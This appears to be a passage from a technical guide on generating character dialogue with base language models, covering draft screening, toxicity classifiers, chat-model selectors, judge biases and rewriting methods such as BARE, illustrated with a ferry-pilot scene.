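The judge probably scored the base model too low. It also rated how much each message read like something a user would write, and gave the base model 23 and GPT-4o 90. But on a separate measure of style, the base model's messages were about twice as similar to the real person's as GPT-4o's were (0.28 against 0.14), though they were less similar in meaning (0.29 against 0.46). These results are compatible with base models' high MAUVE scores, which don't measure whether a reply fits its conversation.

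A larger base model should produce fewer broken drafts, though not on every task. When GPT-4o was asked to pick out the synthetic maths problem from a group of real ones, it failed 23% of the time if the 8B base model had written the problem and 44% of the time if the 70B base model had. Chat models can break down too, and Zhu and colleagues report no maths results for the 8B chat model because its output derailed.

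#### Failures in lightly tuned models

In their quality check, Gul and colleagues rejected simulated users that copied the goal or an earlier turn word for word, or that slipped into the assistant's role. They also compared short goals with long ones and counted the turns that conveyed none of the goal.

| User | Passed quality check | Goal conveyed, one item | Goal conveyed, seven items | Turns conveying none of the goal |
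|---|---|---|---|---|
| UserLM-8b | 47.6% | 88% | 47% | 31.2% |
| Suh and colleagues' learned user | 55.5% | 88% | 40% | 31.8% |
| UserLM-2.0 | 89.8% | 99% | 79% | 4.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol, prompted | 99.3% | 96% | 68% | 3.6% |
| Real users | 87.9% | 100% | 99% | 6.9% |

More than half of UserLM-8b's conversations failed the quality check. The failure rate per line must be lower, since one bad turn fails a whole conversation. The middle columns are the best available evidence on aims fading over a conversation. People conveyed nearly every item in a goal, however many there were, while UserLM-8b conveyed less than half of a seven-item goal. Goals with more items usually need longer conversations, so the test can't separate the effect of more items from the effect of more text to keep track of.

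About one in eight real conversations also failed the quality check, so the filter would delete them. Some of these failures are probably mistakes by the judge model, and others may come from people who pasted the same message twice. People repeat themselves in substance much more than word for word, and a third of their turns only restated information they had already given. A repetition filter should therefore remove only long identical passages, so that it keeps realistic dialogue such as a suspect repeatedly insisting that he was at home.

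#### Finding incoherent drafts

Simple string searches catch many of the worst drafts. They can look for web addresses, scene headings, credits, unexpected speaker labels, or any run of ten or more words that also appears in the prompt. This last search catches copying from the examples, but it will also delete a catchphrase of that length, so the writer should list any phrases a character is meant to repeat.

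A base model's own probabilities can help to detect a line that belongs to another speaker. If y is a draft of T tokens, written for Baines after the context c, the software can calculate

d = (1/T) [log p(y | c, "MAN.") − log p(y | c, "BAINES.")]

This compares how likely the line would be after each label. "Please, I only need two minutes" should be much more likely after the passenger's label, which gives a high d. The check takes little compute because the model only has to read the line twice. Its typical mistake would be to delete a line in which Baines mockingly repeats what the passenger said. It will also be of little help when two characters talk alike.

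A similar comparison tests whether a draft belongs in the scene by measuring how much less likely the line becomes without the preceding turns. Wang and colleagues calculated this for real users' messages, though not to filter them. Removing the assistant's last reply lowered the average log probability per token by 0.65 for messages that accepted or acknowledged the reply and by 0.40 for messages that corrected it, so the measure does reflect whether a line depends on what came before. Messages that started a new topic depended more on who the user was. A filter based on the previous turns would therefore tend to delete changes of subject, which characters often use to avoid a question. These studies did not try either comparison on fiction, so a builder should set the thresholds by reading drafts on both sides of them.

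Detecting invented facts requires understanding the scene, which in practice takes a chat model with a list of established facts. The model should reject drafts that contradict the list but only flag drafts that add to it, since a writer might want to keep an addition like the half-past-six boat. The filter's main mistake would be rejecting deliberate lies, such as a smuggler's claim that the crates hold tinned fish, so the list should state what each character knows and what each is prepared to lie about.

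A single line can't show whether the model has lost track of a character's aim, since she needn't mention what she wants every time she speaks. Screening has to cover the whole scene to determine whether she pursued her aim at any point. It may be easier to prevent the problem by restating the aim in the latest scene heading, where the model reads it just before writing.

### Toxicity

Base models learn abusive language from the web, and assistant training removes a good deal of it. In *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026) gave base and chat models the same prompts, some toxic and some harmless, and scored the continuations with Perspective, a Google tool that rates text for toxicity, insults, threats and profanity.

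| Model | Toxic after harmless prompts | Toxic after toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 20.3% | 98.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2.6% | 62.8% |
| Mistral 7B, base | 21.7% | 99.5% |
| Mistral 7B, chat | 4.7% | 79.3% |

It isn't clear what these percentages measure, but they are probably the share of outputs above some toxicity threshold. Zhang and colleagues describe them as average toxicity scores, but Llama's base model has 98.8% on toxic prompts and a maximum score of 0.84, and an average can't be higher than the maximum. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) uses the same term, toxicity probability, for the chance that a continuation scores at least 0.5 on Perspective. If Zhang and colleagues instead counted prompts for which at least one of several continuations crossed the threshold, the rate per draft would be lower than 20%. The comparison between models is safer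 because the same procedure produced every row. After harmless prompts, the base models were about five to eight times as likely as their chat versions to produce toxic text.

The prompt affected toxicity even more than the choice of model did. Zhang and colleagues also read a selection of toxic outputs and judged that the toxicity in all of them came from the prompt. A writer who wants one vicious insult in a scene should therefore keep insults out of most of the examples in the prompt.

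Drafts from chat models still need screening. In *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026), between 34% and 40% of the responses from four chat models were toxic. The prompts came from ToxiGen, a dataset about demographic groups that the paper used as a stress test, so the rate for ordinary dialogue should be much lower.

#### Why a toxicity classifier can't judge a scene

Suppose a foreman in a play about a dock strike uses a slur for the immigrant workers. The writer needs that line because the rest of the scene is about what the workers do next. In a draft of the ferry play, Baines uses the same slur to the woman with the bicycle. The writer would cut that line because she has only asked if there is room.

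A standard toxicity classifier scores only the line itself, so two lines with the same wording get the same score, and no threshold can keep one and reject the other. Adding the whole scene doesn't solve this, because hostile lines around the draft would raise its score, and the classifier is trained to rate how offensive a text is, not whether a speaker has a reason to say it.

Toxicity classifiers also miss threats that use no rude words. If a smuggler looks at a passenger's daughter and asks, "Does she swim?", the line would probably get a low score. The same classifiers flag content that many stories need. Perspective has a score for flirtation, which Zhang and colleagues treat as a subtle form of toxicity, and a filter that did the same would reject most love scenes.

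There is no agreed definition of toxicity to apply to fiction. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026) tested models on five main toxicity datasets, ranging from news comments to gaming chat, each with its own definition. A builder can check how well a toxicity classifier suits a project by running it on published plays or novels of the same kind. If it flags 15% of the published lines, it will probably flag a similar share of good drafts.

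The classifier is still useful for choosing which drafts to review. A person or a chat model can then read each flagged line with the scene and the character description, and judge whether the character has a reason to say it to that listener. A few kinds of content, such as sexual material involving children or a real person's private details, should be removed no matter who is speaking. Since the classifier misses quiet threats, someone should also read a sample of the lines it passed.

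#### When harmful content is part of realism

Kang and colleagues argue that a simulation of people sometimes needs harmful content. For example, a simulated online community without abuse would be useless for developing moderation tools. Their argument depends on who receives the output. In their intended uses, the output goes to a study of human behavior or to another model, and no member of the public talks to the simulated person.

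They accept that this may change, for instance in a community that mixes real and simulated members. They say the usual protections for content written by people can then apply, and the chat model that supervises the base model can filter out harmful drafts or enforce the community's rules. Fiction usually has human readers, so it falls under these conditions. A novelist can rely on an editor's judgement, but a role-play app that sends lines straight to a user has to filter them first. A training set for such an app is an awkward case in between, because the harm could come later, from a model that learned to be abusive without being asked.

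### Ignored instructions

A chat model treats a prompt line such as "Baines never reveals the cargo" as an instruction, but a base model treats it as text to continue. Stories that begin by mentioning a secret usually reveal it, so putting the rule at the top of the prompt could make a base model more likely to break it.

Examples work better than rules. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) gave base models a prompt of about 1,000 tokens, containing three questions with polished answers and then a new question to answer. With this prompt, called URIAL, the base version of Mistral 7B's answers scored 4.63 out of 5, compared with 4.44 for the official chat version. They concluded that a good base model may need much less assistant training than people had assumed.

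*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) later tested several base models with the same prompt on MT-Bench, where each request has a follow-up. The base models did significantly worse than their chat versions on the follow-ups. The paper suggests this is because the examples contained only single exchanges. This matters for a character with a secret, since people who get no answer usually ask again. At least one example should show the character still refusing to reveal the secret when asked a second time.

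Both studies measured how well base models act as assistants, which is the opposite of what a dialogue writer wants. Wang and colleagues sorted users' turns into six types, such as opening a new topic, supplying information, correcting the assistant and accepting its answer. They then told the model which type to write next, which is closer to a stage direction. Stating the type raised the base model's accuracy from 40% to 56%, and GPT-4o's from 51% to 77%.

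Those figures make every model look better than it is, because two of the six types made up 81% of the turns. In a stricter test, each model had to write all six types of turn for the same conversation. The base model got 41% right, where guessing would get 17%. It did better than UserLM-8b (20%) and another tuned user simulator (23%), neither of which had learned to follow such directions. After Wang and colleagues tuned the same base model on labelled turns, it got 66% right, and reinforcement learning raised that to 75%. The final figure may be slightly too high, since the model that checked the answers had also supplied the reward.

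A 41% success rate is less of a problem when drafts take little compute to generate. If drafts succeeded independently, at least one of eight would follow the direction 98.5% of the time. In practice, all eight drafts will fail for some scenes. The checker also makes mistakes. Wang and colleagues' checker agreed with expert labels on 88% of turns.

Tuning on human dialogue also helps, and starting from a base model doesn't seem to hurt. Naous and colleagues found that user models trained from base and chat checkpoints stayed in their role and kept to their goal about equally well.

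#### Turning a rule into examples and a check

If Baines is carrying rifles and mustn't say so, the simplest protection is to leave the rifles out of the prompt, because the model can't reveal a secret it wasn't given. It may invent a cargo, but a check can catch that.

The writer then adds scenes in which people ask about the crates. A deckhand asks what's in them, and Baines says, "Weight." A customs officer asks, and she tells him to read the label. He asks again, and she asks whether he can swim. These scenes should make up only part of the pool, and the rest should show her answering ordinary questions. A stage direction such as "(changing the subject)" before her line can also work if some of the examples use directions the same way.

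The check after generation has two parts. The first is a search for words such as "rifle", "gun" and "ammunition". This would wrongly reject "It's not guns, if that's what you're after", which gives nothing away if Baines says it about every cargo, and it would miss "Keep your pipe away from those". So in the second part, a chat model should read every line, whether or not the search caught it, and judge whether the listener could work out from it what is in the crates. Narrow questions like this are safer than asking whether a line is good or natural, where chat models tend to favour their own style.

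### The order of the filters

Filters that use little compute should generally run first, so that the heavier ones have fewer drafts to process. More exactly, if a filter uses k units of compute per draft and rejects a share r of the drafts it checks, total compute is lowest when the filters run in order of increasing k/r, provided that they reject drafts independently. For example, a filter that uses 1 unit and rejects 5% of drafts has a ratio of 20, so it should run before one that uses 10 units and rejects 40%, which has a ratio of 25. That order uses an average of 10.5 units per draft, against 10.6 for the reverse. The order matters much more when one filter is a large chat model that uses hundreds of times as much compute as a string search.

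The table shows how 10,000 drafts move through such a sequence. All the numbers are invented, including the initial split between 4,000 usable drafts and 6,000 unusable ones.

| Step | Bad drafts removed | Good drafts lost | Drafts left |
|---|---|---|---|
| String searches for empty lines, credits, labels and web addresses | 1,500 | 40 | 8,460 |
| Long passages copied from the prompt or another draft | 700 | 160 | 7,600 |
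| Probability comparisons for speaker and scene | 1,300 | 300 | 6,000 |
| Toxicity classifier, which only flags | 0 | 0 | 6,000 |
| Chat model checks facts, secrets and flagged lines | 2,000 | 350 | 3,650 |

The builder ends up with 3,650 drafts, 3,150 good and 500 bad. The chat model, by far the most expensive step, has processed 6,000 drafts instead of 10,000. But the filters have also discarded 850 of the 4,000 good drafts (21%), although no single step discarded more than 10% of the good drafts that reached it. Gul and colleagues' validity test likewise rejected about one in five real conversations.

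If the 10,000 drafts were eight attempts at each of 1,250 lines, and an average of 36.5% passed screening, about 33 lines would have no usable draft, assuming that drafts fail independently. The real number would be higher, because all eight drafts of a line tend to fail when the scene is difficult. Those lines need a better prompt, since more samples from the same prompt will mostly fail in the same way.

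A builder has to estimate the number of good drafts by reading a sample. Reading 200 unfiltered drafts is enough to estimate the usable share to within about 7 percentage points. Reading 100 of the drafts that each filter rejected shows what it removes by mistake. With the invented numbers, about 15 of every 100 drafts that the chat model rejected would be good. If most of those 15 are rude, evasive or odd in a way that suits the character, the filter is bringing back the assistant habits that using a base model was meant to avoid, and the builder should loosen it even if a few more broken drafts get through.

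## Having a chat model choose among drafts

After screening, a line may still have several usable drafts, and a builder with thousands of lines can't make every choice by hand. Kang and colleagues have a chat model pick a draft, but don't allow it to change any of the words. They call the pair of models a tandem model.

### The tandem procedure

For each turn, the base model samples N drafts independently from its usual prompt. The chat model then reads the conversation and the numbered drafts, judges how well each one fits, and returns one of them character for character. In symbols,

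û = argmax s(u, c) over u ∈ {u₁, …, u_N}

where c is the conversation, u₁ to u_N are the drafts in the candidate pool, and s(u, c) is the selector's score for draft u in that conversation. The draft with the highest score becomes the character's line, û.

The ban on rewriting keeps the selector's style out of the dialogue. A selector that could edit might turn "Ramp's up. Half six tomorrow." into "I'm sorry, but the ramp is already up." Under the ban, the worst it can do is choose a poor draft. Kang and colleagues reason that chat models are good at telling which line fits but bad at writing one that sounds like a person. They tell the selector to copy the chosen text exactly. It's safer to ask only for the draft's number and let software fetch the text, because a chat model copying a misspelled line may correct it.

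Kang and colleagues describe two kinds of selector. The User Agent first writes a plan covering what the speaker believes, wants and intends to do next, then scores the drafts and returns the best one. For Baines, the plan might be that she believes the tide is falling, wants to leave and intends to end the argument. The base model isn't given the plan and gets the same plain transcript as when it works alone. Critique Only makes no plan. It goes through the drafts in order, marks each one pass or fail on every criterion in a rubric, and returns the first that passes them all.

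Planning could bring back the habit of having characters state every goal outright, because a chat model that has just written "wants to be away before the tide drops" may favour a draft in which Baines says exactly that. Kang and colleagues report one set of scores for each pair of models and don't compare the two variants, so there is no evidence on which is better.

### How tandem models scored

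The chat version of Qwen3-14B selected the drafts in these experiments. For most of the results, it chose among drafts by the base version of Mistral-Small-24B, a larger model. The table compares that pair with the Mistral base model alone and with Mistral's chat version.

| Conversations | MAUVE: base / tandem / chat | Vendi score: base / tandem / chat |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 0.97 / 0.93 / 0.90 | 6.2 / 5.4 / 5.1 |
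| WildChat | 0.97 / 0.97 / 0.62 | 6.0 / 5.1 / 5.5 |
| LMSYS-Chat | 0.95 / 0.94 / 0.70 | 6.2 / 5.3 / 5.3 |
| MultiWOZ | 0.67 / 0.87 / 0.67 | 5.1 / 3.9 / 3.9 |
| DialOp | 0.59 / 0.57 / 0.49 | 6.4 / 5.8 / 4.8 |

The tandem's replies resemble people's about as closely as the base model's do, as measured by MAUVE, and much more closely on MultiWOZ. But selection reduced variety, lowering the Vendi score on all five collections by 10 to 22%. On WildChat, the tandem was less varied than Mistral's chat version. Kang and colleagues' claim that the tandem "preserves near-base diversity" is about Reddit, and it is fair there.

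The clearest gain is in the mix of dialogue acts on MultiWOZ. For sequences of three turns, the tandem diverged from people by 0.280, compared with 0.330 for the Mistral base model and 0.389 for Qwen3-14B's chat version. For single acts, the divergence fell from 0.181 to 0.088. No other model in the comparison did as well on either measure, not even the Qwen2.5 chat models that had beaten their own base versions. A base model's pool of drafts often contains a suitable act, and the selector seems to pick it.

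A control experiment shows that the variety comes from the base model, not from the selection. With the same selector, the Vendi score on Reddit was 5.6 when the base version of Qwen3-14B wrote the drafts and 3.1 when the chat version did. Sampling many drafts from a chat model and picking the best is therefore not a substitute for drafting with a base model.

On MultiWOZ, the selector raised the Mistral base model's MAUVE score from 0.67 to 0.87 but lowered the Qwen3-14B base model's from 0.71 to 0.40. Kang and colleagues don't explain the difference, and they give dialogue-act scores only for the pairing that did well. The drop is a good reason to test a particular pair of models before relying on this method.

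In a Reddit thread about a team shooting game, a player complains that people hate his favourite class and mentions that he uses a jetpack. The tandem's reply for him includes "i just love spamming buttons" and has the loose punctuation of a real comment, but it also gives him a rocket launcher, a mistake the selector didn't filter out.

The experiments had no fictional characters, and each test replaced a single turn in a real conversation. They therefore don't show whether a selector keeps a character's intentions consistent through a whole scene, although fading intentions were one of the problems that tandem models were meant to fix. Kang and colleagues also don't report how many broken drafts the selector removed, how many drafts were in the pool or what criteria the rubric contained.

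### How many drafts to sample

Without a published pool size to copy, a builder can work one out. If a share p of drafts is usable and drafts succeed independently, the chance that a pool of N contains at least one usable draft is

1 − (1 − p)^N

With 30% usable, eight drafts give 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94%.

| Usable share of drafts | 4 drafts | 8 drafts | 16 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34% | 57% | 81% |
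| 30% | 76% | 94% | 99.7% |
| 50% | 94% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |

In practice, when one draft of a line is unusable, the others are more likely to be unusable too. Suppose that 55% of drafts are usable in half the scenes and only 5% in the other half. The average is still 30%, but the chance of getting at least one usable draft out of eight is 99.8% in the easy scenes and 34% in the hard ones, or 67% overall. A builder should therefore estimate p separately for different kinds of scene instead of using the project-wide average.

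The remaining pools contain nothing usable, but Kang and colleagues' Critique Only prompt still requires the selector to choose a draft. That is reasonable in an experiment that needs a reply for every turn, but in a dataset it adds a bad line where there would otherwise be none. Even with a usable draft in 94% of pools, a set of 10,000 turns would contain nearly 600 forced choices, and about 45% of ten-turn conversations would include at least one. A bad line can also make later turns worse, because it becomes part of the base model's context.

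The selector should therefore be able to answer "none", in which case the software can sample another eight drafts. In the example with easy and hard scenes, the second batch raises the overall success rate only from 67% to 78%, so after a second failure it makes more sense to change the prompt or ask a person to write the line. As with the screening filters, someone should read a sample of what the selector rejects.

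### A rubric for the ferry pilot

The three earlier drafts for Baines were a curt refusal ("Ramp's up. Half six tomorrow."), a muddled joke about a bride, and a plea that should have been the passenger's line. Suppose the pool also has a fourth: "I'm sorry, sir, but boarding has closed. The next boat is at half past six tomorrow, and I'd be happy to save you a seat."

| Criterion | Curt | Bride | Plea | Polite |
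|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baines is speaking, not the passenger | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| She refuses to take him | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Nothing contradicts the established facts | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| The man could follow every part of it | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| She doesn't apologise or offer help | pass | pass | pass | fail |

Only the curt draft meets every criterion. (The new boat at half past six only needs flagging.) Without the last criterion, the polite draft would also pass, and a selector asked for the best reply might well prefer it.

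The last criterion applies only to this scene. Baines was almost kind to the boy who asked about his grandfather, and a rubric that always banned warmth would make her equally gruff in every scene.

A rubric could also cover what a character knows. Kang and colleagues are exploring a version in which the supervising model estimates the probability that someone with the character's background would know a given fact, then accepts a draft containing the fact with a chance equal to that probability. If it rejects the draft, the base model tries again with an instruction to avoid the fact. Base models follow such instructions badly, so drawing more drafts may be easier in practice. For fiction, the software should also make the random choice once per fact and record it, because otherwise a farmhand might know how a telegraph works in one chapter and not in the next.

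### Whether the selector restores assistant habits

A selector can make a character more polite without changing any lines, by always picking a draft that contains an apology. Suppose every draft is usable, one in ten is polite on average, and the selector always picks the politest. The chosen line is then polite whenever the pool contains a polite draft, which happens 57% of the time with eight drafts and 81% with sixteen. A larger pool makes a usable line more likely, but it also increases the effect of the selector's bias on the dialogue.

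Researchers have measured several such biases, though mostly on assistant answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found in a small check that four of five chat models chose answers with headings and bullet points 17 to 40 percentage points more often than two human readers did. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) describes a tone bias, in which a polite or empathic answer may score above a blunt one with the same facts. This bias matters most for Baines, but nobody seems to have measured it on fictional dialogue.

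The best evidence on role-play comes from *RoleRMBench & RoleRM* (Ding, Feng and colleagues, 2025), which asked trained annotators and chat models to choose the better of two replies by the same character in the same conversation. GPT-4o agreed with the annotators 69% of the time, GPT-5 68% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 65%, where guessing would give 50%. Many of the disagreements were over close comparisons between two fluent replies, so a chat model should do better at telling a good line from a programme credit.

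Ding and colleagues then trained a small reward model on people's rankings of five candidate replies, and it agreed with the annotators 88% of the time. The rankings followed much the same criteria as the test, which probably helped. Even so, a builder who can collect a few thousand human rankings may get a better selector by training a small model on them than by using a well-known chat model.

Chat models may also prefer writing like their own. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reviews the research and describes the effect as real but small, uneven and mostly due to style. It cites Wataoka and colleagues, who found that models give higher scores to text that is more predictable to them, whoever wrote it. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Chae, Kim and colleagues removed style from the comparison by having ten models judge sets of story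 constraints instead of prose. The models no longer preferred their own selections, but they still gave higher scores to anything labelled as theirs.

In a tandem model, the base model writes all the drafts, so the chat model has none of its own to favour. But a preference for predictable text can still lead it to choose the draft closest to what it would have written. That would fit the fall in variety that Kang and colleagues measured, though choosing the best-fitting draft would reduce variety somewhat even without bias. The high MAUVE scores suggest that the drift was modest. It would probably be worse if a builder added a few drafts by a chat model to the pool, because the selector might keep choosing those.

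#### Taking the first draft that passes

The rule used by Critique Only limits the problem. If the drafts are in random order and the selector takes the first one that passes, then for any passing draft u

p(u is chosen) = p(u | c) / p(pass | c)

The numerator is how often the base model writes that draft, and the denominator is how often it writes any draft that passes. The rule removes the failing drafts and leaves the passing ones in their original proportions. If one in ten passing drafts is polite, one in ten chosen drafts will be polite, however large the pool.

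This holds only if the selector follows the rule. A chat model that sees eight drafts at once may compare them anyway, or favour a position in the list. Showing it one draft at a time, in the order the base model wrote them, and stopping at the first one that passes prevents this and takes less sampling. If 30% of drafts pass, the average is 3.3 drafts per line instead of eight. The builder gets an acceptable line rather than the best one, so a person should read all eight drafts for a story's most important scenes.

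The wording of the rubric matters just as much, because a biased criterion will distort even the first-pass rule. As in screening, a narrow criterion such as "She refuses to take him" is safer than "The reply is natural and engaging". *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu et al., 2026) offers some support for narrow questions. In that study, 21 models compared 50,013 pairs of responses, both overall and on 87 separate qualities such as clarity and detail. When two models disagreed about which response was better overall, they still agreed on the separate qualities about 86% of the time. Much of the disagreement came from weighing those qualities differently. Gemma-3-27B, for instance, gave more weight to empathy than to correctness.

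Giving the models a rubric did not let the researchers control these weights directly. Requiring a draft to pass every criterion avoids this problem, because warmth can't make up for failing on the facts. Some narrow questions are still hard to judge. Models that disagreed on the winner agreed about factual accuracy only 64% of the time, so a person should check the verdicts on established facts most often.

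A builder can measure their selector's bias by comparing the drafts it chooses with a random sample of those that passed. If 10% of the random drafts contain an apology or an offer of help and 30% of the chosen ones do, the selector is reintroducing the assistant's style into the dialogue.

### Choosing lines for a whole cast

All of these methods choose one line at a time, so the ferry pilot and the harbour master can end up with the same joke. *TalkMatrix* (Tsutsumi and Jinnai, 2026) chooses the lines for a whole cast together. It arranges the dialogue as a grid, with a row for each character and a column for each situation, and generates 16 candidates for every cell. A program then searches for the combination that does best on four criteria.

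- Character consistency: a character's lines resemble a reference for that character.
- Situation consistency: the lines in a column fit the description of the situation.
- Character diversity: different characters' lines in the same situation differ from one another.
- Situation diversity: one character's lines differ in content from situation to situation.

The program measures all of these with embeddings and doesn't use a chat model to choose. One embedding captures content. A second, trained to place similarly written texts close together regardless of topic, captures style.

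Each criterion takes the score of the worst character or situation, so that one dull character can't hide behind five lively ones. The total is

F = min(w₁C₁, w₂C₂, w₃C₃, w₄C₄) + λR

where C₁ to C₄ are the four criteria and the weights w put them on comparable scales. R rewards lines that are typical of the candidates for their cell, and λ sets how much this counts. Using the minimum means that a grid scoring 0.7 on everything beats one that scores 0.9 on three criteria and 0.2 on the fourth, although the second has the higher average.

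A grid of six characters and six situations has 16³⁶ possible combinations, too many to try. The program starts from a random grid and goes through the cells one by one, switching each to whichever candidate most improves the total. It makes eight passes, repeats the process from 30 random starts and keeps the best grid. The search takes about five seconds on one graphics card and isn't guaranteed to find the best possible grid.

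Tsutsumi and Jinnai tested TalkMatrix on 25 board-game scenarios, in which characters such as warriors from China's Three Kingdoms period react to moments like a good move or a defeat. Another chat model, GLM-4.7, scored each grid out of 10. TalkMatrix averaged 6.44 and random choice 5.46, with TalkMatrix scoring higher in 17 scenarios, the same in 3 and lower in 5. Picking the line that best suited the character in each cell separately scored about the same as random choice (5.48), and picking the line that best fitted the situation scored worse (4.84). When the researchers dropped character diversity from the criteria, TalkMatrix lost its advantage over random choice.

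The paper's results only partly support its claim that the gain comes mainly from choosing lines jointly. Taking the most typical candidate in each cell raised the score to 6.04, which is more than half of the improvement. The judge also had instructions to look for the same four qualities that the program optimises, and no people rated the lines.

Selection also can't produce a voice that isn't in the pool of candidates, a limit the paper's own example suggests. A chat model, Qwen3.6-27B, wrote every candidate. In the grid that TalkMatrix chose for a game of Go, three of the six characters respond to defeat with "Hahaha" (translated, as all the dialogue was in Japanese), while none do in the random grid.

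Drafts from a base model should offer more voices to choose from, but nobody has reported trying this. A builder who tries it should screen the drafts first, because a line can have the right style and subject and still make no sense. The reward for typical lines would remove many broken drafts from a base model's pool, but it would also tend to remove the strange, good ones. The character references should be lines that a person wrote, such as the example scenes for Baines. Tsutsumi and Jinnai had a model generate theirs, and a program that rewards similarity to a chat model's writing will favor drafts that resemble it.

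For a story written scene by scene, filling one column at a time did nearly as well as searching the whole grid (6.32). A writer can therefore add a new situation and choose every character's lines for it together, without revising finished scenes.

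## Having a chat model rewrite drafts or share the writing

A selector can only accept or reject a whole draft, even when just part of it is good. Baines's line about the bride, for example, begins with a good joke and ends in a muddle. A chat model allowed to edit the line could keep the joke, but it might also rewrite the rest in its own style.

Two methods let a chat model contribute words. In BARE, the chat model edits each draft after the base model writes it. In BACo, the two models take turns writing a single text. The published tests cover maths problems, emails, chatbot requests and story continuations, so applying their results to character dialogue is partly guesswork.

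### How BARE works

In BARE (Base-Refine), Zhu and colleagues give a base model a one-paragraph description of the task, three finished examples, and the marker that opens a new example. The model writes a fourth example, and they repeat this until they have 500 or 1,000 drafts. A chat model, called the refiner, then improves each draft in a separate request. Each request includes the three examples and one draft, so the refiner can't copy ideas from the other drafts, but it can still make the same kind of change to all of them.

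For maths problems, the rewriter was told to make the draft more similar in style to the examples, remove ambiguity and correct errors, without changing the theme. In one draft, 45 children are going on a trip in buses that hold 23. The base model answered that the school needs one bus because the other 22 children can take the school's van, which the question hadn't mentioned. The rewriter kept the trip and the numbers, changed the question to say that the school has no other vehicle, and corrected the answer to two buses.

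Cutting the van is a good edit to a maths problem, but a story editor might have kept it because it's the only surprising thing in the draft.

### Whether rewriting improves the drafts

Zhu and colleagues judged the rewritten items partly by their "indistinguishability rate", which is how often GPT-4o, given one synthetic item and three real ones, fails to pick the synthetic one as the worst. Random guessing would give a rate of 75%.

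When the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B rewrote the 70B base model's drafts, the rate rose on all six tasks, including from 44% to 54% for maths problems and from 31% to 72% for questions about medical abstracts. For Usenet posts it rose from 78% to 93%, well above chance. This suggests that rewriting made the posts more typical than real ones, which isn't a success for a dataset of characters.

Usefulness for training is a more practical test of the data. The maths experiment that compared base and chat data also included rewritten drafts. It used 1,000 training problems from each source and the same 500-question test.

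| Source of the training problems | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| No training | 21.8% |
| Llama 70B chat model | 17.8% |
| GPT-4o | 22.4% |
| Llama 70B base model | about 22% |
| The benchmark's own human-written training set | 26.6% |
| Chat drafts, rewritten by the Llama chat model | 25.4% |
| Base drafts, rewritten by the Llama chat model | 29.8% |
| Chat drafts, rewritten by GPT-4o | 30.8% |
| Base drafts, rewritten by GPT-4o | 35.8% |

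(One passage in the paper gives 32.8% for the pipeline that uses only Llama 70B models. The tables give 29.8%, and show that the 32.8% came from GPT-4o rewriting drafts by the smaller 8B base model.)

Base drafts alone barely helped the small model, but rewritten base drafts helped it more than real problems did. *Leveraging Base Language Models for Few-Shot Synthetic Data Generation*, the workshop version, reports in its abstract a 101% improvement over data from chat models alone. That figure compares 35.8% with the Llama chat model's 17.8%, although GPT-4o did the rewriting. The improvement over problems that GPT-4o wrote alone is 60%. The 17.8% is also uncertain, since another table gives 22.4% for what seems to be the same condition.

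The last four rows separate the effect of the base model from the effect of rewriting. Using base drafts instead of chat drafts added 4.4 points with the Llama rewriter and 5.0 with GPT-4o. Zhu and colleagues conclude that base models are a key reason why BARE works. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because both gains are smaller than the margin of error on the difference between two such scores, which is about 6 points if the two sets of answers are treated as independent. The similar gains with both rewriters strengthen the evidence somewhat.

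Rewriting itself seems to have mattered more. The score was 22.4% with problems GPT-4o wrote on its own and 30.8% with Llama chat model drafts that it rewrote. Neither set involved a base model, and their variety was almost the same. Rewriting may have helped partly because it fixes wrong answers, which are harmful in a maths lesson. Dialogue has no answer to get wrong, so I would expect a smaller benefit there.

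The choice of rewriter also matters, and a stronger model isn't always better. A model trained on unrewritten base drafts answered 73% of the medical questions correctly. Accuracy was 79% when the Llama chat model had rewritten the drafts and 63% when GPT-4o had, although the test had only 100 questions. Zhu and colleagues point out that a model that writes good items can still be bad at improving them.

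BARE's advantage also depends on having few examples. A repeat of the maths experiment used pools of 3 to 3,000 real problems, with three drawn at random for each prompt. The chat model's data improved as the pool grew and caught up with BARE's at around 100 problems. If dialogue behaves the same way, a builder who has a hundred varied scenes by good writers has less reason to use BARE than one who has three.

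### Variety of content and variety of voice

Zhu and colleagues say that rewriting preserves the base model's variety. They measure variety by embedding similarity, where lower similarity means more variety, and show nearly identical distributions for maths and coding problems before and after rewriting. Their appendix also has results for emails and Usenet posts, which are closer to dialogue.

| Source | Maths | Emails | Usenet posts |
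|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B base drafts | 0.313 | 0.350 | 0.162 |
| Rewritten by the Llama chat model | 0.305 | 0.406 | 0.134 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | 0.302 | 0.356 | 0.285 |
| Llama 70B chat model alone | 0.421 | 0.450 | 0.246 |

The claim holds for maths. With emails, the Llama rewriter lost more than half of the base model's advantage over the chat model. A spam filter trained on the rewritten emails also did worse than one trained on the raw drafts (F1 of 0.771 against 0.819). GPT-4o preserved the variety of the emails but left the Usenet posts less varied than those the chat model wrote alone. That last result is strange, because GPT-4o made the 8B base model's posts slightly more varied. A builder can't assume that a rewriter that works for one kind of text will work for another.

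Even the good results don't show that a rewrite keeps a character's voice, because voice is largely in the wording, which embeddings mostly miss. "Owed me a winch" and "He owed me a winch, as it happens" have nearly the same meaning and would get similar vectors, but only the first sounds like Baines. A rewriter could give every character the same voice and hardly change the similarity score.

BARE also instructs the rewriter to match the style of the examples, which calls for some of this smoothing. A uniform style does no harm in a maths dataset. With dialogue, the effect depends on whose lines the examples contain. Three exchanges with Baines might pull a draft towards her voice, but one line each from Baines, a deckhand and a customs officer would pull all three voices towards an average.

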